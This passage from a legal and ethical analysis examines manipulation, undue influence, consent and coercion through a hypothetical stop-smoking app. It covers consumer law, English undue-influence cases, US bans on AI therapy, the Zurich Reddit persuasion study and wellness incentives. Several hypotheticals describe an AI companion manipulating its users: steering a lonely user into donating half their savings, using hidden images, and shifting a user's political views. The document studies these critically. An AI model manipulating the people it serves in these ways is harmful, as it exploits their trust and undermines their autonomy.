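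A more specific law, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, also covers subscriptions sold online. Before charging people for a subscription that renews automatically, a company must clearly disclose the important terms and obtain informed consent. It must also provide a simple way to stop the charges. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. A stop-smoking company could not justify making cancellation difficult by arguing that it was protecting its subscribers' health.

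Like the EU directive, the FTC Act leaves out many organisations with no commercial purpose. It covers corporations only if they operate for their own profit or that of their members, so a genuine charity usually falls outside it, though state consumer laws may still apply.

### Texas: a ban based on intention

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025, in force since 1 January 2026, deals with manipulation in one short section. Section 552.052 bans developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage" physical self-harm (including suicide), harm to another person, or criminal activity.

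An earlier Texas bill, HB 1709, used wording close to that of the EU's ban, which refers to subliminal techniques, material distortion and significant harm. The enacted section mentions none of these. Liability depends on the developer's or deployer's intent, regardless of whether the influence is open or hidden, or whether anybody acts on it.

This gives a well-meaning company almost complete protection. The makers of a stop-smoking app aim at none of the listed results, so they can use hidden images, false statistics or a needy chatbot character without violating the section. Careless companies are protected too. If a wellness chatbot encourages a depressed user to attempt suicide, and its developer did not intend this, the section is unlikely to apply. The EU's AI Act could apply to a similar failure if the chatbot used a manipulative technique and the company should have foreseen the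 harm.

The Texas AI law covers some people whom consumer law misses, because it does not require a sale. But only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and he or she must give a company notice and 60 days to correct a violation before suing. Texas also has a general consumer protection law against deceptive practices, so complying with the AI law would not make a false health claim lawful.

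### Version 2 under four tests

In its original form, version 2 uses hidden images only to put people off cigarettes. Suppose a company charges for the app and advertises its price honestly, and the images work and harm nobody.

The EU directive applies less clearly to this case than to the renewal case. Its general clause concerns consumers' economic behaviour "with regard to the product", which appears to mean the trader's own product. The hidden images influence decisions about cigarettes, which the company does not sell. A stronger argument is that the company left out important information when it sold the app. Many people would want to know that an app contains subliminal images before paying for it, and some would choose another.

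The FTC could make a similar argument about deception. Its case would be strongest if the company said the app works through, for instance, "helpful tips and relaxing videos" without mentioning the images, because the omission would make the description misleading. Unfairness would be much harder to prove. Users cannot avoid images they do not notice, but if the images cause no substantial injury, the claim would fail before the FTC weighed the benefits.

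| Test | What decides the case | Would benefit to users help the company? | Likely result for version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Whether the practice is likely to change a transactional decision | No | Unlawful if knowing about the images would have put average consumers off buying the app |
| FTC deception | Whether a material statement or omission is likely to mislead | No | Probably unlawful if the company's description of the app hides the images |
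| FTC unfairness | Whether there is substantial, unavoidable injury that benefits do not outweigh | Yes | Probably lawful |
| Texas AI statute | Whether the company aims at self-harm, harm to others or crime | Not directly, since only the aim matters | Lawful |

The company could remove most of the risk under the first two tests by describing the images clearly before anyone paid. Users would then know what they were buying, even though they could not see each image as it appeared. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act might be stricter. If courts read it as a ban on manipulation as such, the company would have to show that influence is not manipulation when people have agreed to it but cannot notice it happening.

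## Relationships of trust: undue influence and informed consent

A priest, a carer or a helpful neighbour may have great influence over someone without selling anything or telling a lie. English judges developed the doctrine of undue influence for gifts and contracts that result from such relationships. They have applied it even when the recipient meant well, so it is directly relevant to companies that build chatbots meant to help people.

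### Recipients who acted in good faith

Miss Allcard, the claimant in *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), joined a religious sisterhood, took a vow of poverty and gave its leader almost all her property. Ridge explains in *Equitable Undue Influence and Religion* (2024) that the leader did not benefit personally and spent the income on welfare work in the local slums. Some years later Miss Allcard left for another religious group, and later still she asked for what remained of her property.

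She lost at the trial, where the judge concluded that she had acted freely. The Spectator reported in February 1887 that she was unusually intelligent, had taken good advice, though not from a lawyer, and knew exactly what she had done. The Court of Appeal disagreed about her gifts. Lord Justice Lindley found no pressure beyond what came with the training, the vows and the rules of the sisterhood, but nobody independent had told her that the vows had no legal force. She would have recovered what was left of the gifts if she had not waited so long to claim it.

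Lord Justice Cotton explained that a court intervenes in such cases on grounds of public policy, to prevent people from abusing a relationship of trust, and does not need to find a wrongful act. Lord Justice Bowen added that Miss Allcard had every right to give her property away, and described the rule as "a fetter placed on the conscience of the recipient".

Taken alone, this reasoning would cast doubt on every birthday present from a child to a parent. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, explained why it does not. Most of the appeals concerned wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. Lord Nicholls held that two facts together normally shift the burden of proof to the recipient:

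1. The giver placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that person had gained some other ascendancy over the giver.
2. The transaction calls for explanation, because the ordinary motives of people in that relationship do not readily account for it.

If the recipient then offers no satisfactory explanation, the court infers undue influence, which lawyers call a presumption. For some relationships, including doctor and patient or solicitor and client, the law takes it for granted that one party placed trust in the other. It must still be shown that the transaction calls for an explanation, since Lord Nicholls thought the law would deserve ridicule if it presumed that a patient had paid a doctor's reasonable fees under undue influence.

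*Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002) shows that a recipient's good character counts for little once the presumption of undue influence arises. Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, came to depend on a neighbour, Susan Osborn, who shopped for him, visited him in hospital and brought him meals. In autumn 1999 he gave her £297,005, nearly 92% of his readily available money. The gift was his own idea, and he had been raising it for almost a year. He died a few weeks later without a will, and one of his cousins sued.

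The trial judge believed that Mrs Osborn was genuinely fond of Mr Pritler and upheld the gift. The Court of Appeal set it aside. Mrs Osborn had never told him how much he was giving her, and nobody had warned him that cashing in his investments would bring a tax bill of nearly £50,000. He had only about £27,000 left in cash. Her lawyer argued that unimpeachable conduct should be enough to save the gift. Sir Martin Nourse held that it would not be. He also doubted that her conduct had been unimpeachable, because she had lied to the family's solicitors after Mr Pritler's death.

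Acting in good faith therefore does not rebut the presumption of undue influence, but the presumption may not arise if the transaction had a good result. Lord Nicholls confirmed that a claimant does not have to show that the transaction was disadvantageous, but observed that questions of undue influence will seldom arise if it was harmless. If a carer persuades an elderly man to move £500 into an account that pays more interest, the transaction does not call for an explanation, so the presumption does not arise. If the man could prove that the carer had bullied him into it, he could still have the transaction set aside, however sensible it was.

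### The American test

American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a non-binding summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Section 177 defines undue influence as "unfair persuasion" of a person who is under the persuader's domination, or whose relationship with the persuader justifies assuming that the persuader will not act against that person's welfare. Under the official commentary, the main question is whether the means used seriously impaired the person's free and competent judgment. An unfair bargain, a lack of independent advice and the person's susceptibility all count as evidence, but none is decisive.

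The best-known example is a Californian case, *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police had arrested a schoolteacher on criminal charges that were later dropped, and he had gone about 40 hours without sleep when his superintendent and principal came to his flat. By his account, they said that they had his best interests at heart and that he should resign at once because there was no time to see a lawyer. The court allowed his claim of undue influence to go ahead. It listed signs of excessive persuasion, such as an unusual time or place, a demand for an immediate decision, several persuaders acting together and the absence of advisers. A chatbot that suggested a large donation at two in the morning and urged the user to transfer the money within a few hours would show at least two of these signs.

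Section 177 is more lenient toward a well-meaning persuader than *Allcard*, because the claimant has to show that the persuasion was unfair. In practice the difference can be small. According to ACTEC Foundation's *The New Undue Influence*, most states help people who challenge a gift or will by inferring undue influence from a confidential relationship and suspicious circumstances. Pennsylvania has a stricter rule, quoted in LexBlog's *Cherished Friend or Undue Influencer* (2026), under which a gift to someone in a confidential relationship with the giver fails, even without fraud, unless there is full proof that the giver acted freely and knew the consequences.

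### A chatbot asks for half the savings

Suppose the character in version 5 of the stop-smoking app has helped a lonely user to quit, and the two still talk every evening. The company admires a charity that runs free stop-smoking clinics and has set the character to recommend it, but takes no commission. The user has £80,000 in savings and, after several weeks of conversations about the clinics, gives the charity £40,000. A year later the user regrets the gift and asks an English court to undo it.

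The size of the gift probably calls for explanation. Lindley included charity among the ordinary motives that can account for a gift, so a donation of £100 would raise no presumption. A donation of half the user's savings is harder to explain that way, unless perhaps the user has substantial other wealth or has supported such clinics for decades.

**The influencer.** The character cannot be a defendant. Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) confirms that AI has no legal personality in English law, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has raised the idea of legal personality for AI, but New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the Commission made no specific proposal and did not think current systems were advanced enough. The company could not easily disown the character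 either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, cited by the law firm Jones Walker, a Canadian tribunal rejected an airline's attempt to avoid liability by treating its website chatbot as a separate entity.

The company's "influence" is harder to identify, since its staff may never have read the conversations. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that the law has never treated intent as only a matter of someone's inner state, and that courts routinely infer it or impute it to others. Their argument would matter most if the user alleged deliberate pressure, because a court that relies on the presumption of undue influence does not have to find that anyone intended to pressure the user.

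The charity has the money, though, and it did nothing except accept a donation. English law protects some innocent third parties. For example, a bank that lends against a wife's share of the home keeps its security unless something about the loan should have made it suspicious and it failed to take steps such as making sure she had advice. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards v One Savings Bank Plc* (2025) expanded when a lender should be suspicious. According to Linklaters' *Supreme Court extends application of the Etridge Protocol*, this now includes any joint, non-commercial loan where more than a trivial part is for one borrower's sole benefit.

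The charity is in a weaker position than a bank because it gave nothing in return. The trial judge in *Allcard* remarked that, had he found undue influence, he would have had to order even innocent holders to return the property. American contract law gives third parties more protection. Under section 177, the transaction stands if the third party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the influence, and either gave value or materially relied on the transaction. A charity that had hired nurses because of the gift could similarly argue that it had relied on it.

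No leading English case decides whether a person can place trust and confidence in software. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, doubts that the doctrine of undue influence fits. Judges have found undue influence in relationships between people, where one person learns how to sway the other because they are close. An AI system can learn this from data about someone who does not know the system is there. Faraoni concludes that an influence nobody perceives cannot amount to the kind of relationship the doctrine requires.

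That is persuasive for version 2, whose users do not see the hidden images. It is much less persuasive for version 5, whose users know the character well and talk to it every day. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes how trust itself makes people vulnerable, since they are less likely to take advice from someone they do not trust. Lord Nicholls refused to limit the doctrine to a list of relationships and included reliance, dependence and vulnerability among its possible signs. On that reasoning, a court should consider how far the user depended on the character, whether or not the character has a mind.

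Legal scholars are beginning to argue along these lines. Paterson and Bant (2026), in *The undue influence of AI assistants, agents and companions*, acknowledge that courts generally apply the doctrine to influence between humans, but point out that AI companions pursue purposes defined by humans. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, goes further, arguing that a system's own speech can create a relationship of trust, for which the company that deployed it is responsible. Marks bases duties of loyalty and care on that relationship, though the user in the example needs only the relationship, not those duties.

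The company could object that its users trusted the character to help with smoking, whereas Lord Nicholls spoke of trust in managing someone's financial affairs. But Mr Pritler's dependence on Mrs Osborn also began with shopping and conversation. The chat history would also help the user's case by providing a record of the conversations, which was lacking in *Hammond*, where one party to the crucial conversations was dead. The transcript would not show why the system chose its messages, however, and Smakman (2025) warns in *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection From Chatbot Harms* that British data protection rights produce only general information about how a company uses personal data.

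**Independent advice.** The usual way to keep a large gift from being set aside is to show that the giver had advice from somebody independent and qualified. An adviser would have to explain how giving away £40,000 would affect the user's future and how much would remain for illness or old age. An adviser who knew how the app worked could add that the company had written the character to encourage attachment. The adviser need not approve of the gift, according to Estates Gazette's summary of *Etridge*.

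A suggestion from the character that the user "might like to speak to someone" would achieve very little. A second chatbot from the same company would not be independent, and it is doubtful whether another company's chatbot would count as a qualified adviser. Even good advice from a human solicitor may fail because, as Lord Nicholls accepted, someone can fully understand a gift and still make it under another's influence. This is a real possibility if the user talks the gift over with the character after seeing the solicitor.

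### What a court can undo

A successful claim makes a gift or contract *voidable*, meaning it stands until the victim has it set aside. The user could lose this right by confirming the gift after the influence had ended, or by waiting too long, as Miss Allcard did. Lindley also thought she could not have recovered money the sisterhood had already spent on its charitable work, as she had wished. If the clinics had spent £25,000 of the £40,000, the user might recover only the remaining £15,000.

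The same character may also have encouraged the user to stop seeing a brother who smokes, or persuaded the user to adopt its view of tobacco taxes. Undue influence offers no remedy for either, because there is no gift or contract to set aside. Smakman describes a legal analysis, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the law firm AWO, of a companion that gradually moves its user towards more intolerant political views. The analysis found no clear recourse in UK law for influence on opinions.

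Small transactions also fall outside the doctrine of undue influence. Faraoni imagines a sleepless father who distrusts pills. A seller's AI system learns from his data that he buys things when his baby's safety is at stake. It shows him true stories about accidents caused by tired parents, then advertises sleeping pills the day before a long drive. He pays a fair price for pills that may do him good. No court would find that the purchase called for explanation, and duress does not apply because it covers threats and he felt none.

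In a later article, *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, Faraoni points out that the EU's ban on manipulative AI does not apply in England, so English law determines whether such contracts are valid. The thesis proposes that courts consider the motive the system planted and treat the contract as invalid even when its terms are fair. That would protect the father's control over his own decisions, but it would also let buyers challenge ordinary purchases they were happy with at the time. Sellers would then have trouble knowing which sales were safe from challenge.

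### Informed consent to treatment

The doctrine of undue influence lets people escape an agreement after they have made it. *Informed consent* is given beforehand and makes lawful an intervention that might otherwise be a wrong. For example, a surgeon who operates on a patient does not commit assault if the patient has agreed. But the agreement must also be based on adequate information, and doctors have sometimes withheld information for the patient's own good.

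The UK Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would be too wide to pass through her pelvis. Her obstetrician did not tell her, believing that most women who heard of this risk would ask for a caesarean section and that this was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders got stuck during delivery, and he was born with severe disabilities.

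The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. Doctors may withhold information if they reasonably believe it would seriously damage the patient's health, but not to stop the patient from making a choice the doctor considers unwise.

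A clinic that used the hidden images from version 2 would face the same difficulty as the obstetrician. It might expect many patients to refuse if told about the images, and believe they would be wrong to refuse. *Montgomery* suggests that their likely refusal is a reason to tell them. The EU's recital 29 likewise makes explicit consent a condition of its exception for medical treatment.

### State limits on AI therapy

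Several American states do not allow AI to provide therapy, even with the client's consent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and keeping notes, but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions independently or detect emotions. These prohibitions have no exception for clients who agree.

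Consent does matter for one permitted use. If a therapist records or transcribes a session and uses AI to help with the records, the client must first receive written notice of the system's purpose and agree to it. Under the Act, consent must be specific, informed, in writing and revocable, and a company cannot obtain it through general terms of use or deceptive actions. Most people who tap "I agree" when they install an app would not have consented by this standard.

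In the terms used for the stop-smoking app, the Illinois ban is a rule about method, so a chatbot would violate it even if it cured every client. Harm affects only the size of the penalty, which can reach $10,000 per violation.

Whether the app itself is covered depends largely on how its company presents it. The Act defines therapy as services to diagnose, treat or improve mental or behavioural health, and its list of licensed professionals includes drug counsellors, so help with an addiction could qualify. But it exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. This exemption would probably apply to version 1, which gives general information. The Act would be more likely to cover the character in version 5, especially if the company advertised it as a counsellor.

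Other states have passed laws of different kinds. Nevada passed its law shortly before Illinois, as described in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *States crack down on AI for behavioral health care* (2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists five more states. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026) adds Nebraska, whose law requires disclosure and limits what a chatbot may claim to be.

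| State | Main rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | No claims that AI can provide professional mental health care, and no AI as a substitute for it; $15,000 penalties | Passed June 2025 |
| Tennessee | No AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals | In effect 1 July 2026 |
| Nebraska | Chatbots must disclose that they are AI and may not present themselves as designed for professional mental health care | Enacted 14 April 2026 |
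| Vermont | No mental health services delivered independently by AI | In effect 17 June 2026 |
| Maine | No AI therapy without a licensed professional; a breach is an unfair trade practice | In effect 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots; limits on therapists' own use of AI | In effect 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not make independent treatment decisions | In effect 1 January 2027 |

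Utah regulates mental health chatbots but does not ban them. Quartz (2026) points out that the same chatbot could comply with Utah's disclosure rules but break the law in Illinois. The UK has no comparable ban. Its medical device rules apply only to products intended for a medical purpose, and Smakman thinks an assistant marketed for "wellbeing or emotional support" would probably fall outside them.

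Supporters of the bans can argue that consent does little to protect people in distress, because they cannot easily judge whether a chatbot is competent. States have long required human therapists to hold a licence for the same reason, even when clients would accept an unlicensed one. But the bans remove an option for people who cannot find or afford a human therapist. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College with 210 adults, Heinz and colleagues found that a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot reduced symptoms of depression considerably more than being on a waiting list did. Researchers supervised its conversations, so the trial is weak evidence about unsupervised products. Still, it suggests that licensing tested chatbots would protect clients while cutting off fewer people from help than a complete ban would.

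### Deception in research

Researchers sometimes need to influence people without their knowledge, because people who know an experiment is about persuasion may behave differently. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception if the study has significant expected value and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, a step called *debriefing*, and let participants withdraw their data.

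US federal regulations known as the Common Rule govern much publicly funded research. They let an ethics board waive informed consent if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare. When appropriate, participants must receive the relevant information afterwards. A study's benefit to society therefore does not by itself make deception acceptable.

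Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with millions of members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. The researchers used accounts that posed as ordinary members. The forum's rules required members to disclose AI-generated comments, but the researchers did not disclose theirs.

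Some comments came from invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For the personalised comments, the researchers used another AI model to guess each target's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political views from their past posts. Their instructions to this model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

The researchers reported in a draft summary that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. Caution is warranted because a delta records what someone declares in public on the day, and the human comments came from ordinary members who may not have been trying very hard. Still, the result was rare evidence about people who had not signed up for an experiment.

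The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators only after finishing the experiment, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. The researchers said that a human had checked every comment for harmful content. They argued that society needed to know how well AI could persuade people in realistic conditions, so that platforms could defend themselves against malicious users. They also argued that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic.

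An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan. It called the project exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply with the platform's rules. According to the moderators, the researchers then changed their plan from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

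When the moderators complained, the university first replied that the project offered important insights at minimal risk and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit threatened legal action. The university then announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would review such studies more strictly. It had already given the lead researcher a formal warning.

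The claimed benefit was real enough, but it did not show that deceiving the forum was necessary. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on arguments from the same forum by recruiting people to rate the replies, without posting anything there. That method was less realistic, but Velez and colleagues later came closer to everyday conditions with voters who had agreed to use a research chatbot, though the chatbot tried to persuade them covertly. Members of r/changemyview had agreed to hear one another's arguments, which is weak evidence that they had agreed to hear arguments from invented rape survivors or to have software guess their ethnicity.

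### Agreeing in advance to unnoticed influence

People cannot agree to a technique they have never heard of, but they may be able to agree in advance to one they will not notice when it is used. For example, the Common Rule already exempts from its full requirements some brief, harmless behavioural experiments that use deception, if the adult participants agree beforehand to be left unaware of the purpose or misled about it.

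Similarly, the American Medical Association's ethics code lets a doctor give a patient a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, if the patient has agreed in general terms to receive one. The patient knows what kind of treatment to expect and why, but the doctor does not have to say which pill is the placebo, because that would spoil the effect.

A company could ask users to consent to version 2 in a similar way. Before the first video, it would tell them that the app will show unpleasant images of cigarettes too briefly for them to notice. It would also tell them what side effects are possible, how long the programme lasts and how weak the evidence is. Users would not need to know when each image appears. This is like Sunstein's example of an alcoholic who authorises his wife to manipulate him into staying sober, except that the user is dealing with a company that may have other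 aims.

The consent should therefore cover only a stated purpose. A user who agrees to images that discourage smoking has not agreed to images that encourage them to renew their subscription. The app also should not be free to influence the decision to withdraw, because a technique that can keep users from leaving removes the protection that leaving gives them.

The timing of the request also matters. If the character in version 5 waits until the user is fond of it before asking permission to use stronger methods, the agreement has the same weakness as Miss Allcard's gifts, because the user might fully understand the request and still be unable to refuse. The company could largely avoid this problem by asking in its own name during set-up, before the user has formed any attachment.

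A *self-binding agreement* goes further, since the person wants the influence to continue even if they later object. A smoker might tell the app on Monday morning to ignore any request to stop the images, then tell it to stop on Friday night while craving a cigarette. The first instruction may better reflect the smoker's settled values, but the second is also a decision by an adult who understands the consequences.

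In medicine, a patient's later decision normally prevails, and a patient who is able to decide can withdraw consent at any time. Dutch mental health law makes an exception for people with a recurring mental illness, who can set out in advance the circumstances in which they want compulsory treatment, even if they resist it at the time. The law requires safeguards for these declarations, including the involvement of a psychiatrist. Craving a cigarette is very different from having a psychotic episode, and a private company has none of those safeguards.

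A closer model is Britain's GAMSTOP scheme, which lets people exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months and doesn't let them cancel early. The scheme is acceptable partly because it works openly and only blocks a service. Gamblers who change their minds know what is stopping them, whereas a smoker who had locked in the hidden images would go on being influenced without seeing how.

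A shorter delay might be a reasonable compromise. The app could stop showing the images 24 hours after a smoker asks it to, which is long enough for most cravings to pass. But in the EU, people must be able to withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, as easily as they gave it. If the company relied on consent to use a smoker's relapse records to choose the images, it would have to stop using the records as soon as the smoker withdrew that consent. For the rest of the 24 hours, it could show only images it had chosen without the records.

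## Coercion and reward: why the law treats threats and offers differently

Suppose one version of a stop-smoking app pays users for each smoke-free day, and another reports each relapse to the user's insurer, which raises the premium. Both versions are open about this, but most legal systems are far more suspicious of threats than of rewards, even when the same amount of money is at stake.

### Threats, offers and baselines

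Modern discussion of coercion begins with a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Under the simplified version of his conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, a robber coerces a passer-by if he tells her that keeping her money will have a bad consequence, she believes him, and she hands the money over at least partly to avoid that consequence.

An offer has the same logical form as a threat. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company with an expensive cure. The difference is whether refusing leaves a person worse off than their *baseline*, the situation they would otherwise be in. Someone who refuses the robber loses a life they would have kept, while someone who turns down a travel agent's holiday package goes without a holiday, as they would have anyway.

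It is often unclear which baseline to use. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one morning promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, which Kiener calls the statistical baseline, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, the moral baseline, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

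Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987), which drew on American case law, uses a moral baseline and sets two conditions for coercion. The proposal must threaten to leave people worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating their rights, and they must have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers meets the first condition but would rarely meet the second.

Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. Joel Feinberg's example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother has sex with him. He did not cause the illness, and she is free to refuse, but refusing means her child dies. David Zimmerman would call an offer coercive only if the person making it had blocked a better option, as when an employer stops a worker from finding other jobs and then offers poor wages.

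### A discount or a surcharge

An insurer that charges smokers €130 a month and non-smokers €100 can advertise the €30 difference as a discount for non-smokers or a surcharge for smokers. Under the statistical baseline, the right description depends on what people paid before.

| Previous price for everyone | Change for a smoker who carries on | Change for a smoker who quits | Kind of proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
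| €130 | None | Saves €30 | Offer |
| €100 | Pays €30 more | None | Threat |
| €115 | Pays €15 more | Saves €15 | Mixed; a threat under the usual test, because refusing leaves the smoker worse off |

The moral baseline depends on what smokers ought to pay. If premiums should reflect each person's expected medical costs, and a smoker costs €130 a month to insure, the insurer wrongs nobody by charging €130. If everyone should share the costs equally at €115 each, a smoker charged €130 pays €15 too much. Arguments about whether a premium is coercive are therefore often arguments about what makes insurance fair.

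A surcharge can also be a threat without being coercive. Most people could pay another €30 and go on smoking, but someone with €40 left after rent and food might have no acceptable alternative to quitting.

American rules for employers' health plans avoid the choice of baseline by applying the same limits to rewards and surcharges. The Department of Labor's *FAQs about Affordable Care Act and Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (2026) defines a "reward" to include the absence of a surcharge. For programmes that aim to reduce tobacco use, the maximum is 50% of the total cost of employee-only coverage, compared with 30% for most other health targets. If that coverage costs $8,000 a year, a smoker may have to pay up to $4,000 more than a non-smoking colleague.

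The plan must also give smokers another way to earn the full reward, usually a stop-smoking course. This requirement has led to more than 80 proposed class actions, according to Groom Law Group's *Clearing the Air*. An employee who pays a surcharge of $100 a month and completes the course at the end of June will have paid $600. Courts are divided on whether the employer must refund that money, according to Thomson Reuters' *Agency FAQs Provide Enforcement Relief and Clarification on Wellness Program Reward Requirements*. In August 2026, three federal departments announced that they would not take action against plans that only remove the surcharge for the months after an employee completes the course. But the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) points out that this guidance does not bind courts in private lawsuits.

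### Skinner's argument about rewards

The psychologist B. F. Skinner thought rewards deserved at least as much suspicion as threats. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he argued that people notice punishment and resist it by running away, fighting back or campaigning for rights, but they enjoy rewards and so don't resist them. As a result, he thought, writers on freedom had taught their readers to recognise tyrants but had done nothing to help people who were content under control. If Skinner was right, we would expect the law to protect people from threats, which they complain about, but not from control by reward.

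One of Skinner's examples was prisoners who volunteer for risky drug experiments in return for better living conditions or a shorter sentence. Everyone would protest if the prison forced them to take part, but Skinner doubted that they were really free when the state had also imposed the conditions they wanted to escape. He believed that people's surroundings always control their behaviour, and he wanted societies to design that control deliberately. He did not conclude that rewards were wrong.

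The argument leaves out a good reason for treating rewards more leniently. People who turn down a genuine reward keep everything they had, so they may accept rewards because they have nothing to fear, not because they fail to notice the control. The prisoners are a harder case because the state controls both the reward and what they have without it. American courts soon faced the same problem in mental hospitals.

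### Selling patients their own beds

In the 1960s, psychologists who built on Skinner's work introduced *token economies* on psychiatric wards. Patients earned tokens for behaviour such as washing, dressing or doing chores, and exchanged them for things they wanted. Many long-stay patients had become passive, and the staff hoped to prepare them for life outside. But on some wards the things for sale included meals, a comfortable bed, privacy and permission to walk in the grounds.

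In *Wyatt v. Stickney* (1972), federal judge Frank Johnson set minimum standards for Alabama's mental hospitals. Every patient had a right to an adequate diet, a comfortable bed, visitors, religious services and regular exercise. Hospitals could not require patients to do maintenance work or make privileges depend on it. Patients could volunteer for such work if they were paid at least the minimum wage.

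Wexler (1973), in *Token and taboo*, examined what this meant for token economies. If every patient has a right to a bed and a meal, staff cannot withhold them and make patients earn them as rewards. They have to offer extras instead, such as something a particular patient likes. But Wexler recognised that some severely withdrawn patients might respond to little except the basic comforts that the court had barred staff from using as rewards.

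In effect, Judge Johnson replaced the statistical baseline with a moral one. On a ward where nobody gets a comfortable bed without tokens, a bed in exchange for tokens looks like an offer, but once patients are entitled to the bed, the same proposal is a threat to withhold it. Locking users' own photos in an app and releasing one for each smoke-free day would be the same kind of threat.

The case only partly supports Skinner. The court protected patients from control by reward only where the reward was something they should already have had. The federal court ended the case in 2003, by which time many states had their own laws on patients' rights.

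### Rewards for medical information

American law also restricts some genuine rewards, including those that employers offer through wellness programmes. Employers often use these programmes to ask staff about their health or test their blood. The Americans with Disabilities Act allows employers to collect such information only if taking part is "voluntary", and a law on genetic information has a similar condition, but neither law defines the word.

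The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces both laws, once held that employers could not reward staff for this information. In 2016 it allowed rewards or penalties of up to 30% of the cost of covering one employee. On a plan costing $6,000 a year, that is $1,800. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued, arguing that people who could not afford to lose that much would have to reveal their medical history.

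AARP won in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission*, 2017). Judge John Bates found that "voluntary" could mean either free from coercion or unpaid. He accepted that an agency was better placed than a court to decide how large a reward could be before it became coercive, but the EEOC could not explain why it chose 30%. It had borrowed the figure from rules against insurance discrimination, which do not require participation to be voluntary. It also cited "current insurance rates" but conceded that it had not analysed them. Even the American Heart Association, in a supportive letter, wrote that it was "not intuitive that a program is completely voluntary" when so much money depends on it.

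The judge set no limit of his own, but he later cancelled the EEOC's limit from 1 January 2019, as Haynes Boone's *EEOC Wellness Regulations Vacated Beginning in 2019* (2018) reports. In January 2021 the EEOC proposed a much stricter rule, under which many programmes could offer only trivial rewards. Its reason, quoted in SHRM's *EEOC Proposes—Then Suspends—Regulations on Wellness Program Incentives*, was that rewards that were too large would make employees feel coerced. A water bottle would have been acceptable but $50 a month off an insurance premium would not, according to Husch Blackwell's *New Proposed EEOC Regulations Pose Potential Hurdles on Common Wellness Incentives*.

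The EEOC withdrew the proposal after the change of president that month. Epstein Becker Green's *EEOC Withdraws Proposed Wellness Incentive Rules Increasing Employer COVID-19 Vaccination Incentive Uncertainties* describes this as a return to having no guidance on how large a reward can be. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a replacement. Employers must still keep participation voluntary, but they have not been told whether the largest permitted reward is closer in value to a water bottle or to $1,800.

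The judge called the goals of wellness programmes "laudable", but that did not help the EEOC. The condition protects employees' control over private medical information, which an employer could use against them, and has little to do with whether employees become healthier.

### Payments to patients

Federal law limits gifts to patients because of a different concern, corruption. The Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to offer anything of value in return for business that a federal health programme, such as Medicare, pays for. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Another law penalises gifts that are likely to influence which provider a Medicare or Medicaid patient chooses. Officials worry that payments will lead patients to choose the wrong care or provider, and that taxpayers will pay for unnecessary treatment.

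These laws have made clinics wary of *contingency management*, an addiction treatment that rewards patients for results such as a negative drug test. ASPE, a policy office in the US Department of Health and Human Services, says it is widely considered the most effective treatment for stimulant addiction and reports evidence that it works for tobacco too.

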